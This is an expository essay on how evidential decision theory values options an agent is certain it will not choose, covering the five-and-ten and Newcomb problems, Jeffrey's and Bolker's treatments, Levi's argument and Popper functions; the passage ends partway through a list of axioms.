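# The evidential expected utility of options an agent is certain it will not choose

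## What does an evidential agent calculate, and why does it fail at zero credence?

According to evidential decision theory, a rational agent should consider how well things would probably go if it learned that it had taken each option, and choose the option for which the answer is best. It calculates this by averaging the values of the possible outcomes, weighting each by how likely it thinks the outcome is given that it takes the option. This conditional probability is usually defined as a fraction whose denominator is the agent's degree of belief that it will take the option. If the agent is certain that it won't, the denominator is 0, so the option's expected utility is undefined.

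This kind of certainty is fairly common. A person who has irrevocably decided on one act may still want to rank the acts she rejected, as *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) points out, and people often use such rankings to justify what they did. Theorists have proposed several ways to supply the missing number. Some stipulate it, some treat conditional credences as basic instead of defining them as a fraction, some replace the 0 with a positive infinitesimal, and others assume the agent occasionally slips or experiments, so that no option ever has a credence of exactly 0.

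### Credence, utility and desirability

An agent's credence in a proposition is its degree of belief that the proposition is true, a number from 0 to 1. Its utility for an outcome measures how much it wants that outcome. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed traces the measurement of credence to a 1926 paper by Frank Ramsey and the measurement of utility to a 1738 paper by Daniel Bernoulli. He illustrates both with a horse race in which a bettor must put 1 dollar on Red Cadeaux or Dunaden. Winning on Red Cadeaux has utility 8 for him, winning on Dunaden has utility 10, and losing has utility 0. He is 75% confident that Red Cadeaux will win and 25% confident that Dunaden will.

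The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave evidential decision theory its standard form. In his framework acts, states of the world and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent has credences in all of them, its own acts included. The desirability of a proposition A is then

V(A) = sum over outcomes o of u(o) × P(o and A) / P(A)

where u is utility and P is credence. The fraction P(o and A)/P(A) is the ratio definition of conditional probability: the probability of o given A is the share of A's probability that falls where o is also true. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, states it with the proviso that textbooks attach to it, P(A) > 0.

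Suppose Ahmed's bettor gives credence 0.4 to backing Red Cadeaux. He then gives 0.3 to backing the horse and winning, and 0.1 to backing it and losing. The desirability of that bet is 8 × 0.3/0.4 + 0 × 0.1/0.4 = 6. He gives credence 0.6 to backing Dunaden, and 0.15 to backing it and winning, so the desirability of that bet is 10 × 0.15/0.6 = 2.5. According to evidential decision theory, one should take the option with the highest desirability, so he should back Red Cadeaux.

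The horses run the same race whatever the bettor does, so in that case the conditional weights equal the plain ones. The two differ when an option bears on how things turn out. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a student who notices that not studying is more fun whether or not she passes, and concludes that she shouldn't study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. Her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. If she is 90% confident of passing given that she studies and 20% confident given that she doesn't, the expected utility of studying is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and that of not studying is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

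### The five-and-ten problem and Newcomb's problem

Two decision problems are enough to test most proposals. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take exactly one of two bills, a 5 dollar bill or a 10 dollar bill. Let its utility be the number of dollars it gets. As long as the agent has nonzero credence in each option, the desirability of taking the 10 is 10 and the desirability of taking the 5 is 5. The problem becomes interesting only when the agent is already certain which bill it will take, especially if it is certain it will take the 5.

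The physicist William Newcomb invented the other one in 1960. An agent faces a transparent box with 1,000 dollars in it and an opaque box. It may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice. The predictor put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing and nothing if it foresaw two-boxing, and it is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. With utility again in dollars:

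- V(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- V(two-box) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So an evidential agent takes one box. With a 95% reliable predictor and the same sums in pounds, the textbook chapter gives an expected payoff of £950,000 for one-boxing and £51,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

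Whether the agent ought to take one box is a separate question, and there is still no consensus after more than fifty years. People who favour two-boxing point out that the million dollars is either already in the box or not, and that in both cases taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more than taking one. Their opponents reply that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million.

### From one in a billion to zero

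In the horse race, the bettor's credence of 0.4 in his own bet dropped out of the answer. An agent's credence in its own choice drops out in general, as in Newcomb's problem. Let p be the agent's credence that it will one-box. If it thinks the predictor is 99% accurate, its credence that it one-boxes and finds the million is 0.99p, and its credence that it one-boxes and finds nothing is 0.01p.

| Credence in one-boxing | One-boxes, box full | One-boxes, box empty | Desirability of one-boxing |
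|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 990,000 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.00000000099 | 0.00000000001 | 990,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0, undefined |

If each outcome o takes up a fixed share c(o) of A's probability, then P(o and A) = c(o) × P(A), the factor P(A) cancels, and V(A) is the sum of u(o) × c(o). V(A) therefore depends on how A's probability is divided among outcomes, not on how large it is. An agent that thinks the odds are a billion to one against its one-boxing values one-boxing exactly as an undecided agent with the same shares does.

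When P(A) = 0, every P(o and A) is also 0, because the probability of o and A can't exceed that of A. Each fraction P(o and A)/P(A) is then 0/0, which is undefined, not 0 or infinity. A quotient is the one number that gives the numerator when multiplied by the denominator, but every number multiplied by 0 gives 0.

The 990,000 in the last column can't simply be carried down to the bottom row, because at zero credence there are no proportions left to hold fixed. The same is true of the 10 in the five-and-ten problem, where filling in the value is even more tempting. Suppose an agent is certain to two-box and 99% sure that the opaque box is empty. Its credence in one-boxing may have shrunk while its trust in the predictor held, so that the million stayed in 99% of the one-boxing cases. Or it may have come to regard the forecast as unrelated to any one-boxing it might do, so that the million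 was there in only 1% of those cases as they shrank away. Both histories end with the same credences: 0.99 for two-boxing with an empty box, 0.01 for two-boxing with a full one, and 0 for everything else. Two-boxing is then worth 11,000, but one-boxing is worth 990,000 in the limit of the first history and 10,000 in the limit of the second, so the two limits favor different options.

The same problem arises in ordinary probability theory. Hájek uses an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which someone picks a point at random on a perfect sphere. Given that the point lies on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2, yet the equator has no area, so the probability of landing on it is 0. Taking the limit of ever thinner strips around the equator gives 1/2 only for some choices of strips. Strips that are wider in the west than in the east also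 close in on the equator, but they give an answer above 1/2. The probability of the equator itself doesn't determine which strips to use.

Hájek thinks the ratio definition fails even where no limit is needed, and he calls this the zero denominator problem. Suppose someone has learned that a die landed odd and now gives probability 0 to its having landed even. She should still give probability 1 to its having landed even given that it landed even, but the ratio formula returns 0/0. Hájek regards it as one of the most basic facts about conditional probability that any possible proposition has probability 1 given itself. The formula also returns 0/0 for an agent that has become sure it will take the 5 dollar bill, though the claim that it will have 10 dollars given that it takes the 10 seems no more doubtful than the claim about the die. Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic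 notion and that unconditional probability should be derived from it. But the answer in the five-and-ten problem is obvious largely because having the 10 dollars is so closely tied to taking them, and one-boxing has no comparable tie to the million.

### The null proposition in Jeffrey, Bolker, and Luce and Krantz

Decision theorists call a proposition with credence 0 null, and the founders of the evidential approach dealt with null propositions in different ways.

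Jeffrey filled the gap by convention. As Joyce describes it, when P(A) = 1, Jeffrey's formula makes the desirability of A equal to that of "A or not A" and leaves "not A" without a value, which Jeffrey sets to 0. Critics objected that an agent who becomes sure of getting its favourite option thereby becomes indifferent between that option and the status quo. Jeffrey replied by separating the agent's desirabilities before it makes up its mind from its desirabilities afterwards. The status quo can then rise in value once the agent is sure of A, and the agent can say that it is better off. Joyce accepts this reply as far as it goes, but it doesn't restore any difference among the options the agent has ruled out. They all now have the same value, so a person sure of taking A can say that A is better than B, but not that B is better than C.

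Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, formalizes Jeffrey's theory, and his version shows that the theory does not require Jeffrey's 0. Its central rule is that the desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of its parts, weighted by their conditional probabilities. Spohn imposes this rule only on propositions with nonzero probability. Suppose an agent is certain to take the 5. The desirability of "I take one of the bills" is then 5 × 1 plus 0 times the desirability of taking the 10. The total is 5 whether the desirability of taking the 10 is 10, 0, or minus a million. Any number satisfies the rule, including Jeffrey's 0.

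The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, which proves that suitably coherent preferences behave as if they came from credences and utilities. *The Logic of Decision* (Bolker 1998), his notes for a 1998 symposium in Jeffrey's honour, uses two quantities: prob(A), the probability of A, and value(A), the total utility spread over A, with each part weighted by its probability. The desirability of A is value(A)/prob(A). Equivalently, it is the single number x that makes x × prob(A) − value(A) equal 0, a description that is more revealing about null propositions, those with probability 0. If the agent has credence 0.5 in taking the $10, then value(A) is 5, and 0.5x − 5 = 0 gives x = 10. (The dollar scale here replaces Bolker's scale from 0 to 1.) If the credence is 0, the expression is 0 for every x, so it doesn't determine a single number. Bolker's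 existence theorem requires the expression to increase with x, which it can't do for a null proposition. Joyce notes that the theorem therefore yields expected utilities only for nonnull propositions.

R. Duncan Luce and David Krantz, two mathematical psychologists, exclude this case at an earlier point. Their theory of conditional expected utility starts from the observation that an act can rule out some events. In Spohn's account of their motive, someone who decides to take the plane can't have a car crash. So they represent a decision as a function that assigns consequences only to the states within some event, and they require that event to be non-null. An option conditional on something of probability 0 is therefore outside the utility function's domain.

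Spohn would go further and remove the agent's credences about its own acts from decision theory. He argues that they play no role in the choice, because the agent takes the act it likes best, however probable that act is. Bets can't reveal them either. Someone offered enough money to wear shorts in winter will wear them whatever the odds, so her readiness to bet reflects the prize rather than her confidence. On this view P(A) doesn't exist, so it can't be 0. But the conditional credences then need another source. Spohn prefers a model due to the economist Peter Fishburn, which gives the agent a separate probability distribution over consequences for every act, and so takes the conditional credences as given. It is also hard to believe that nobody who is deliberating has any opinion about what she will do. Joyce's decision maker, who has made up her mind and knows it, seems quite coherent.

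### Why causal expected utility stays defined

Causal decision theory, the main rival, avoids this division. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) gives both formulas. The evidential value of an act A is the sum, over states S, of D(S and A) × P(S given A), where D is desirability. The causal value uses P(S) in place of P(S given A). The states in the causal formula are what David Lewis called dependency hypotheses, full descriptions of how outcomes do and don't depend causally on what the agent does. In Newcomb's problem, the two that matter are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty.

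Take an agent that is certain to one-box and trusts the predictor to 99%. Its credence that the box is full is 0.99. Two-boxing has credence 0, so its evidential value is 0/0. Its causal expected utility is

0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000

against 990,000 for one-boxing. No step divides by the credence in two-boxing. An agent certain to two-box has credence 0.01 that the box is full, and it gets 10,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. In both cases two-boxing leads by exactly the 1,000 dollars in the transparent box.

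The calculation works only if each pairing of a state with an act settles what the agent gets. An agent certain to one-box gives zero credence to "the box is full and I two-box", so the 1,001,000 can't come from Jeffrey's averaging and has to come directly from the utility of the outcome. Khan lists this condition among the restrictions that many causal theories need and evidential theory doesn't.

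### Four tests for a repair

Jeffrey's rule is compatible with any expected utility for an option with zero credence, so a proposed repair should be judged by what the agent does with the number it assigns. Four tests seem reasonable.

An agent choosing between the 5 and the 10 should take the 10, even if it starts out certain that it will take the 5. A repair that doesn't produce this choice seems to serve no purpose.

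The agent should also continue to one-box in Newcomb's problem. Those who think two-boxing is correct will find this requirement odd, but the aim is to complete evidential decision theory, and a repair that changes its best-known verdict replaces it with another theory. For example, a repair might have the agent use P(S) wherever P(S given A) is undefined. For an agent certain to two-box, this gives one-boxing an expected utility of 10,000 and two-boxing 11,000, the same values that the causal calculation gives.

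Something other than the theorist's free choice should fix the value, perhaps the agent's evidence, the way its credences approached 0, or a fact about how it makes decisions. If the theorist may pick any number, she can pick numbers that give the right answer in both problems, but those answers would then come from her choice and not from evidential decision theory.

Finally, the value should prove accurate if the agent takes the option. Suppose a repair values taking the 10 at 3. The agent leaves the 10 and never learns that the value was wrong, so its certainty that it won't take the 10 can sustain itself. Valuing one-boxing at 990,000 meets this requirement better, provided that the predictor's record also holds for agents that were sure they would two-box but then one-boxed.

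## Does the missing value matter, and can a default replace it?

The harm from an undefined expected utility depends on when the agent becomes certain it will not choose the option. If it becomes certain after choosing, it only lacks a value for an option it has already rejected. If it is certain beforehand, it has to choose without that value, and its choice may depend on whatever replaces it.

### How an agent becomes certain of its own choice

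An agent usually becomes certain of what it will do by making up its mind. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, describe a model of Joyce's in which the agent's confidence that it will decide on an act rises and falls as it learns how desirable the act is compared with the alternatives. Deliberation normally ends when the agent is certain what it will decide. Because the agent regards its acts as under its control, it is also certain that it will do whatever it decides to do. So once it is certain that it will decide on A, its credence in A is 1 and its credence in every alternative is 0. By then it has already compared the options, while their credences were still positive, so it needs the missing values only if it looks back at the alternatives.

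A computer program may be certain much earlier. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine a deterministic program in a deterministic environment, so it will select exactly one act. If the program has an accurate enough description of its environment, including itself, it gives probability 0 to every act it won't perform. The expected utilities of those acts are then undefined before the program has compared any options, but it needs them in order to choose.

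Confidence in one's own rationality can have the same effect. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, notes that game theorists often assume that players know they are rational and can work out all the rational solutions of the game. Such a player knows before he moves that he won't make any move that belongs to no solution.

An agent can give an option credence 0 without being certain that she won't choose it. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses the example of a fair coin tossed forever. The share of heads converges to one half with probability 1, but it could fail to. Similarly, someone about to pick a number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random gives credence 0 to each number, though she hasn't ruled any of them out. The ratio formula fails for her options too, and nobody would tell her to ignore them all.

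### Two sets of beliefs that support themselves

An evidential program that knows its own code has a further difficulty, which *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes. To calculate its expected utilities, the program has to picture whole possible worlds and then condition on its taking an act. But each of those worlds contains a running copy of the program. To work out what happens in a world, the program must know what the copy chooses, and the copy is doing the same calculation. This never ends. (A causal agent avoids the loop, because it sets the act by hand in each world it pictures and throws away whatever the copy returns. In exchange, it has to picture worlds in which a physical law is broken, which might have consequences of its own.)

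The way out of the loop is to look for beliefs that are consistent with the choice they lead to. In the five-and-ten problem, let p be the agent's credence that it will take the 10. There are only three cases:

- If p is between 0 and 1, taking the 10 is worth 10 and taking the 5 is worth 5. The agent takes the 10, so an accurate credence would have been 1. These beliefs are not consistent.
- If p = 1, taking the 10 is worth 10 and taking the 5 has no value of its own. If the agent fills in any number below 10, it takes the 10, as it expected.
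- If p = 0, taking the 5 is worth 5 and taking the 10 has no value of its own. If the agent fills in any number below 5, it takes the 5, as it expected.

If conditioning on an event of probability 0 may return anything, there are two solutions. The agent may always take the 10 or always take the 5, believing in each case that the other choice would turn out badly. It never finds out that this belief is wrong, because it never makes the other choice.

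One way an agent can come to undervalue a 10 dollar bill is by reading "if I take the 10, I get nothing" as "either I don't take the 10, or I get nothing". An agent that is certain it will take the 5 is certain of that second statement, but it is just as certain of "either I don't take the 10, or I get a million". Frank Ramsey, whom Liu and Price quote, distinguished the two readings. He wrote that when we deliberate and judge that q would probably result from p, the probability is a degree of belief in q given p, not in "not-p or q". A program that confuses them can assign any outcome to an act it is certain it won't perform.

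The agent's evidence doesn't favor either solution. Joyce, following the philosopher David Velleman, thinks an agent's beliefs about its own decisions can be self-fulfilling, so that adopting such a belief gives the agent evidence for it. He uses this to explain why a free agent is justified in believing it will do what it prefers, even though it had no evidence for this before deciding. But an agent that puts a low enough value on taking the 10 believes it will take the 5, and that belief is equally self-fulfilling.

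The two solutions differ in how they respond to a small change in credence. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* calls the one in which the agent always takes the 5 "extremely unstable". If that agent's credence in taking the 10 rises from 0 to one in a billion, it values taking the 10 at exactly 10 and takes it. If an agent that always takes the 10 becomes equally uncertain, it values taking the 5 at 5 and still takes the 10. The essay's proposal, a version of evidential decision theory that uses conditional oracles, relies on this difference. But the instability helps an ordinary agent only if something changes its credence, and an agent whose credence is exactly 0 and whose beliefs are confirmed has no reason to change it.

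### Five defaults

The obvious way to stop the agent from filling in any number it likes is to give it a rule, and five come to mind. The agent could drop an option with credence 0 from the comparison, assign it the worst payoff in the problem, assign it the best payoff that the option could bring, or keep the value that the option had when its credence was still positive. It could also avoid the question by stopping its deliberation just short of certainty. In the table, the agent starts out certain that it will take the 5, or that it will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is worth 11,000 to it. In the last row it is only nearly certain.

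| Rule | Value of taking the 10 | Agent takes | Value of one-boxing | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the option | none | the 5 | none | both boxes |
| Worst payoff in the problem | 0 | the 5 | 0 | both boxes |
| Best payoff the option could bring | 10 | the 10 | 1,000,000 | one box |
| Value when the option was open | 10 | the 10 | 990,000 | one box |
| Stop short of certainty | 10 | the 10 | 990,000 | one box |

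An agent that drops the options it is certain it will not choose will do whatever it is certain it will do, however bad, because it has nothing left to compare that option with. For example, if it is certain that it will burn both bills, it burns them. The agent makes the same choices if it instead assigns the worst payoff to every option it has ruled out.

The default has to be the worst payoff. It can't be 0, because utility scales have no natural zero. Subtracting 7 from every payoff in the five-and-ten problem doesn't change what an undecided agent chooses, but it makes taking the 5 worth −2. An agent that is certain it will take the 5 and values every ruled-out option at 0 would then switch to the 10, even though only the zero point of the scale has changed.

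The default can also be the worst payoff of the particular option. The worst payoff from taking the 10 is 10 dollars, so this default gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. In Newcomb's problem, the worst payoff is still 0 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, so an agent that is certain it will make either choice makes that choice.

### The optimistic rule and the unlabelled button

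The optimistic rule does well in the table, but its success depends on which option the agent is initially certain it will choose. For an agent certain it will one-box, one-boxing is worth 990,000 and the best that two-boxing could bring is 1,001,000, so it takes both boxes. In the table, an agent certain it will two-box takes one box. Whichever option the agent is certain it will choose in Newcomb's problem, it chooses the other, so it cannot have consistent beliefs about its choice.

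Suppose the agent can also press an unlabelled button instead of taking one of the two bills. While undecided, it thinks there is a 1% chance that the button would pay it $1,000 and a 99% chance that it would cost it $100. Pressing is then worth 10 − 99 = −89, and the agent sensibly plans to take the $10 bill. But once it is certain it won't press the button, the optimistic rule replaces −89 with 1,000, and it presses. If it foresees this and becomes certain that it will press, pressing is worth −89 again and it prefers the $10 bill. The rule ignores the agent's evidence about the button whenever the agent is certain it won't press it.

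*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* classifies this kind of optimism as exploration, which seems right. If the agent will face the same button a thousand times, pressing it once could be worthwhile. If it faces the button only once, the rule makes it pay 100 dollars, 99 times out of 100, for information it can't use. A related, deliberately contrary rule has the agent do whatever it can prove it won't do.

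Joyce thinks an agent may have credences in its own acts, but that it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should" or "I am unlikely to do A, so I should". He says there is no danger of this as long as the probability of A doesn't figure in the calculation of A's expected utility. In Jeffrey's formula that probability cancels out whenever it is positive, but the three rules so far bring it back in, because they take effect only at credence 0. An agent that drops the option, or gives it the worst payoff, is in effect reasoning "I certainly won't, so I shouldn't", while the optimistic agent is reasoning "I certainly won't, so I should".

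### Keeping the old value

An agent that keeps the old value doesn't reason like this, because becoming certain it won't choose an option doesn't change the value it gives that option. Keeping the old value also lets Joyce's decision maker rank the acts she rejected, since she remembers the value she gave each one before she decided. That value comes from her own credences, so no theorist has to pick it.

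The value an agent gave an option before she became certain not to choose it can go out of date, however. Suppose a hiker can get home by crossing a bridge or wading through a river. She thinks she'll probably take the bridge, until a ranger tells her that the planks are rotten and she becomes certain that she won't. Her old value for crossing was the value of crossing a sound bridge. To compare crossing with wading, she now needs the value of crossing a rotten one. She can get it by conditioning her old credences on both the ranger's news and her crossing, but only if she once gave some credence, even a tiny one, to crossing the bridge with rotten planks.

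It is also unclear whether the old value still applies. Before the agent decided to take both boxes, its credences given one-boxing were about cases in which it decided to one-box and then did. Now it would have to act against its own decision to take one box. If the predictor forecasts decisions, it will have foreseen two-boxing in such a case and left the opaque box empty, so the old value of 990,000 would be badly wrong. If the predictor forecasts the act itself, the old value may be fine. The agent's earlier credences need not settle what the box would contain if the agent acted against its decision.

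The rule's biggest limitation is that it is least useful to the agents that most need it. A program that has always known its own code never gave positive credence to the acts it won't perform, so it has no old values for them. An agent that began undecided between the bills does have old values, but it valued taking the 10 at 10 and would normally have taken it. It would become certain of taking the 5 only if something went wrong, for example if someone it trusted completely told it that it would take the 5. The rule does help in that case.

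### Stopping short of certainty

Another approach is to say that a deliberating agent's credence in an option never quite reaches 0. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account, as Hájek describes it in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, an agent starts out undecided, with some credence in each option. It calculates the expected utilities, raises its credence in every option that is better than the status quo, and calculates again. By the time it decides, its credence in the act it chooses is virtually 1.

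Under a simple rule of this kind, the agent multiplies its credence in each option by the option's expected utility every round, then divides by the expected utility of the status quo. The status quo's expected utility is the average of the options' expected utilities, weighted by the agent's current credences. If the agent starts at 0.5 for each bill, the status quo is worth 7.5, and its credence in taking the 10 rises to 0.5 × 10/7.5, or two thirds. The odds on the 10 double each round. They are 1,024 to 1 after ten rounds and more than a billion to one after thirty, but the credence in taking the 5 never reaches 0, and taking the 5 is always worth 5. An agent that starts with odds of a billion to one against taking the 10 reaches roughly even odds after thirty rounds and goes on to take the 10. An agent that starts with a credence of exactly 0 in taking the 10 stays at 0, because the rule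 only multiplies credences.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, builds a decision theory on this kind of deliberation. The agent deliberates until its credences stop changing, and it need not end up anywhere near certain of what it will do. Arntzenius calls having these final credences a mixed decision. In Death in Damascus, a standard example, a man chooses between two cities, and Death, who is good at predicting people, waits in the one the man is likely to choose. The more the man inclines towards one city, the more likely he thinks it that Death is there, and the better the other city looks. If he settles on a credence of one half for each, both options have defined values. The deliberation can use either evidential or causal expected utilities, and Arntzenius prefers the causal ones. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases the proposal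 depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities.

For an evidential agent, the value of a very unlikely option depends on why the agent might still take it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior act and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose the agent is choosing between 5 and 10, would take the 10 only if the rays hit it, and repairing the damage costs 20. Then taking the 10 is worth 10 − 20 = −10, and the agent takes the 5. Its credence in taking the 10 is positive, so the ratio formula gives a defined value, but the agent has the same problem as when the credence was 0. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the problem comes from credences given an act, which may reflect what would cause the act, and this has no bearing on what the agent would get by choosing it. They do not think undefined probabilities are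 the real problem.

The values can also shift while the agent deliberates. Rabinowicz describes an argument by Ellery Eells about Newcomb's problem. As the agent becomes more confident that it will one-box, it notices this confidence, and the act then gives it less and less evidence about what the predictor did. Eells argues that the evidential value of one-boxing ends up equal to its causal value. If he is right, an evidential agent that deliberates in this way takes both boxes, and the 990,000 in the last row of the table is only the value at the start of its deliberation.

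### Levi's argument that a ruled-out option is not available

Dropping the option and using the worst payoff tied for the worst results in the table. But the philosopher Isaac Levi defended something very like dropping the option. He held that an agent can choose between options only if it regards each as a serious possibility, meaning that taking it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes. On this view, an agent that is certain it won't take the 10 isn't choosing between the 5 and the 10. As Rabinowicz explains, Levi thinks this is so even if the agent believes that taking the 10 is in its power and would be better. If Levi is right, no value is missing, because the 10 isn't an option for the agent.

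Levi combined this with a betting argument to reach a stronger conclusion, that a deliberating agent should not have credences in its own options. Suppose that an agent prefers the 10 to the 5, and that someone offers it a bet that pays 1 dollar if it takes the 10. The bet costs 99 cents. The agent can now do four things:

- Take the 10 and the bet, for 10.01
- Take the 10 without the bet, for 10
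- Take the 5 without the bet, for 5
- Take the 5 and the bet, for 4.01

The agent will take the 10 and the bet, and would do so at any price below a dollar. The fair price is therefore a dollar, and the agent's betting rate on taking the 10 is 1. If credences are betting rates, the agent is certain that it will take the 10 and gives credence 0 to taking the 5. But then, by Levi's earlier claim, the 5 isn't available to it.

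The same reasoning applies to any inferior option. The only available options would be the ones that the agent's principles of choice permit, so those principles would never exclude anything. Levi calls such principles "vacuously applicable", and he thinks a principle of choice must at least sometimes rule out something we could do. So he gives up the assumption that the agent has credences in its options. If he had kept it, Jeffrey's formula would be undefined for every option that a rational agent ought to consider and reject.

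Hájek disputes several steps of this argument. He says a rational agent need not be certain that it will choose rationally, since its evidence about its own rationality is usually imperfect. Even if it is certain, it may still have to work out which choice is rational, and until then the inferior options are serious possibilities. His most important objection is to the word "available". In the ordinary sense, an option is available to me if I am able to take it. I may be certain that I'll order the red wine and still be able to order the white. If Levi instead means that an available option is one I haven't ruled out, then it no longer seems bad that all the available options are permissible. Having decided on the red, I can still apply my principles to the white and confirm that the red is better.

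This last point requires the white wine to have a value, but its credence is now 0. Hájek can assume it has one because he takes conditional probability as basic. Someone who accepts the ratio formula can't answer Levi this way, though she can still insist that being able to do something is different from not being certain that one won't.

Rabinowicz attacks the betting argument instead. An agent may be willing to take the 10 and the bet together without being willing to take the bet on its own. He compares the agent to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but shouldn't accelerate if he isn't sure he'll change lanes. Likewise, an agent with any doubt about whether it will take the 10 shouldn't pay a dollar for the chance to win a dollar.

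Levi replies that there is no room for doubt in his example. The agent chooses the act and the bet together, and is certain it will carry out whatever it chooses. If someone offers the agent the bet separately, when it isn't choosing between the bills, it may well have an ordinary credence that it will take the 10. But then it isn't deliberating, so the case doesn't bear on his claim.

In the same reply, Levi concedes that his argument works only if credences are betting rates. He thinks a deliberating agent could coherently have some other sort of credence in its own acts, but that such credences would be useless to it. This is a large concession, because there are good reasons to doubt that credences and betting rates are always the same. Hájek is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he had bet a million dollars on it. Offering an agent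 a bet on its own act similarly interferes with the credence the bet is meant to measure. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova takes the intermediate view that an agent may have these credences but shouldn't use them in deliberation as an onlooker would.

The remaining claim, that we can't choose what we are certain we won't do, seems to excuse too much. A man who is certain he will insult his host at dinner would not have the option of keeping quiet, so he couldn't be blamed for not keeping quiet. Likewise, an agent that is certain it will take the 5 would make no mistake by taking it. Rabinowicz mentions a more plausible condition, under which an act is not an option if the agent believes it wouldn't perform the act even if it gave the matter serious thought. Under this condition, the 10 is still an option for an agent that rules it out because it hasn't considered taking it.

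Levi's claim also does not cover every option with credence 0, because he explicitly allows an option to have probability 0 and still be a serious possibility. The woman who picks a number at random regards each number as a serious possibility, so Levi still needs to give her a way to value these options.

### What is left without credences in one's own acts

Like Levi, Spohn rejects credences in acts. Taken literally, this leaves V(A) undefined for every option, unless the agent has conditional credences that don't come from the ratio formula. Rabinowicz notes that such credences are enough for evidential decision theory. The agent would then have a credence that it will get 10 dollars given that it takes the 10, without having any credence that it will take the 10. Ramsey thought this state of mind was evidently possible. Levi also says that the versions of expected utility theory that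 survive his argument are those that start from the probabilities of consequences given each option.

Such an agent needs the right conditional credences to value one-boxing. Suppose it knows that 99% of the people whom the predictor expected to one-box did so, and that 99% of those whom the predictor expected to two-box did that. It still needs to know how often the box was full among people who one-boxed, which also depends on how likely the box is to be full in the first place. If the agent's credence that the box is full is 0.5, its credence that it is full given one-boxing is 0.99. If the first credence is 0.01, the second is only 0.5, and one-boxing is worth 500,000. But a credence that the box is full, together with the predictor's record, also fixes a credence in one-boxing, which is 0.5 in the first case and about 0.02 in the second. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem, set up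 in this way, is not a proper decision problem. The agent avoids the difficulty if it is given the chance that the box is full for each choice, as in the version in which one-boxing is worth 990,000.

Even then, the agent can't have any credence that the box is full, because it could work backwards from that to a credence in one-boxing. This reverses the positions of the two theories, since the causal expected utility of one-boxing uses the credence that the box is full and is now the undefined one. A causal agent can still see that taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more whether or not the box is full. Hájek makes the same point about causal decision theory in general, and he argues that other credences will be missing too. For example, if he is deciding whether to go on holiday to Italy or Iraq, and he believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq, then he can't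 have a credence that she will be worried.

A program with an accurate description of its own code can't leave the gap open, because the description settles what it will do. If it is going to take the 5, it gives credence 0 to taking the 10, and it needs conditional credences that apply even then. Rabinowicz considers allowing these as well, provided the agent's credences can be extended to a complete set that obeys the ratio formula wherever the credence in the act is positive. When the credence in taking the 10 is 0, this condition doesn't constrain the agent's credence that it has 10 dollars given that it takes the 10. That credence can be 1, but it can also be 0, in which case the agent takes the 5.

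## What value do Popper functions give the option?

Jeffrey's formula uses the agent's credence in an option for one purpose, which is to calculate its credences in the outcomes given that option. An agent that already has those conditional credences doesn't need to divide by anything. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote down axioms for conditional probabilities that don't come from a ratio, and the functions that satisfy them now carry his name. With a Popper function P, the desirability of an option is

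V(A) = sum over outcomes o of u(o) × P(o given A)

This looks like Jeffrey's formula, but P(o given A) is now a basic quantity and can have a value even when P(A) = 0.

### Hájek's case for basic conditional credence

The zero denominator problem is only one of Hájek's reasons for treating conditional probability as basic. Another is that a conditional probability can have a value even when its condition has none. Given that he tosses a fair coin fairly, the probability that it lands heads is 1/2. But he hasn't told you whether he likes tossing coins or plans to toss this one, so you may have no credence, not even zero, that he will toss it. You then can't get the 1/2 from the ratio formula, which divides by that credence.

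People often know a ratio without knowing its terms. If two children balance on a seesaw, we know that they weigh the same without knowing what either weighs. One could reply that we can likewise know the ratio of two credences without knowing either one. Hájek answers that the children do have weights, but credences you never formed have no values and so no ratio.

He also points out that unconditional probabilities can always be derived from conditional ones, since the probability of a is its probability given a tautology. He therefore keeps the ratio formula as a constraint. A conditional probability must equal the ratio when the numerator and denominator both exist and the denominator is positive. Otherwise, it may have a value that the ratio doesn't determine.

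This seems a good argument that people have conditional credences where the ratio formula gives none, but it is less helpful about what those credences should be. In each of his examples, something settles the answer: logic for the credence that the die landed even given that it landed even, symmetry for the point on the equator, and a known chance for the coin. But an option that the agent has ruled out may have an outcome whose conditional credence none of these settles.

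### The axioms

Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, use four axioms for a function P that takes two propositions and returns a number from 0 to 1:

- Every proposition is certain given itself: P(a given a) = 1.
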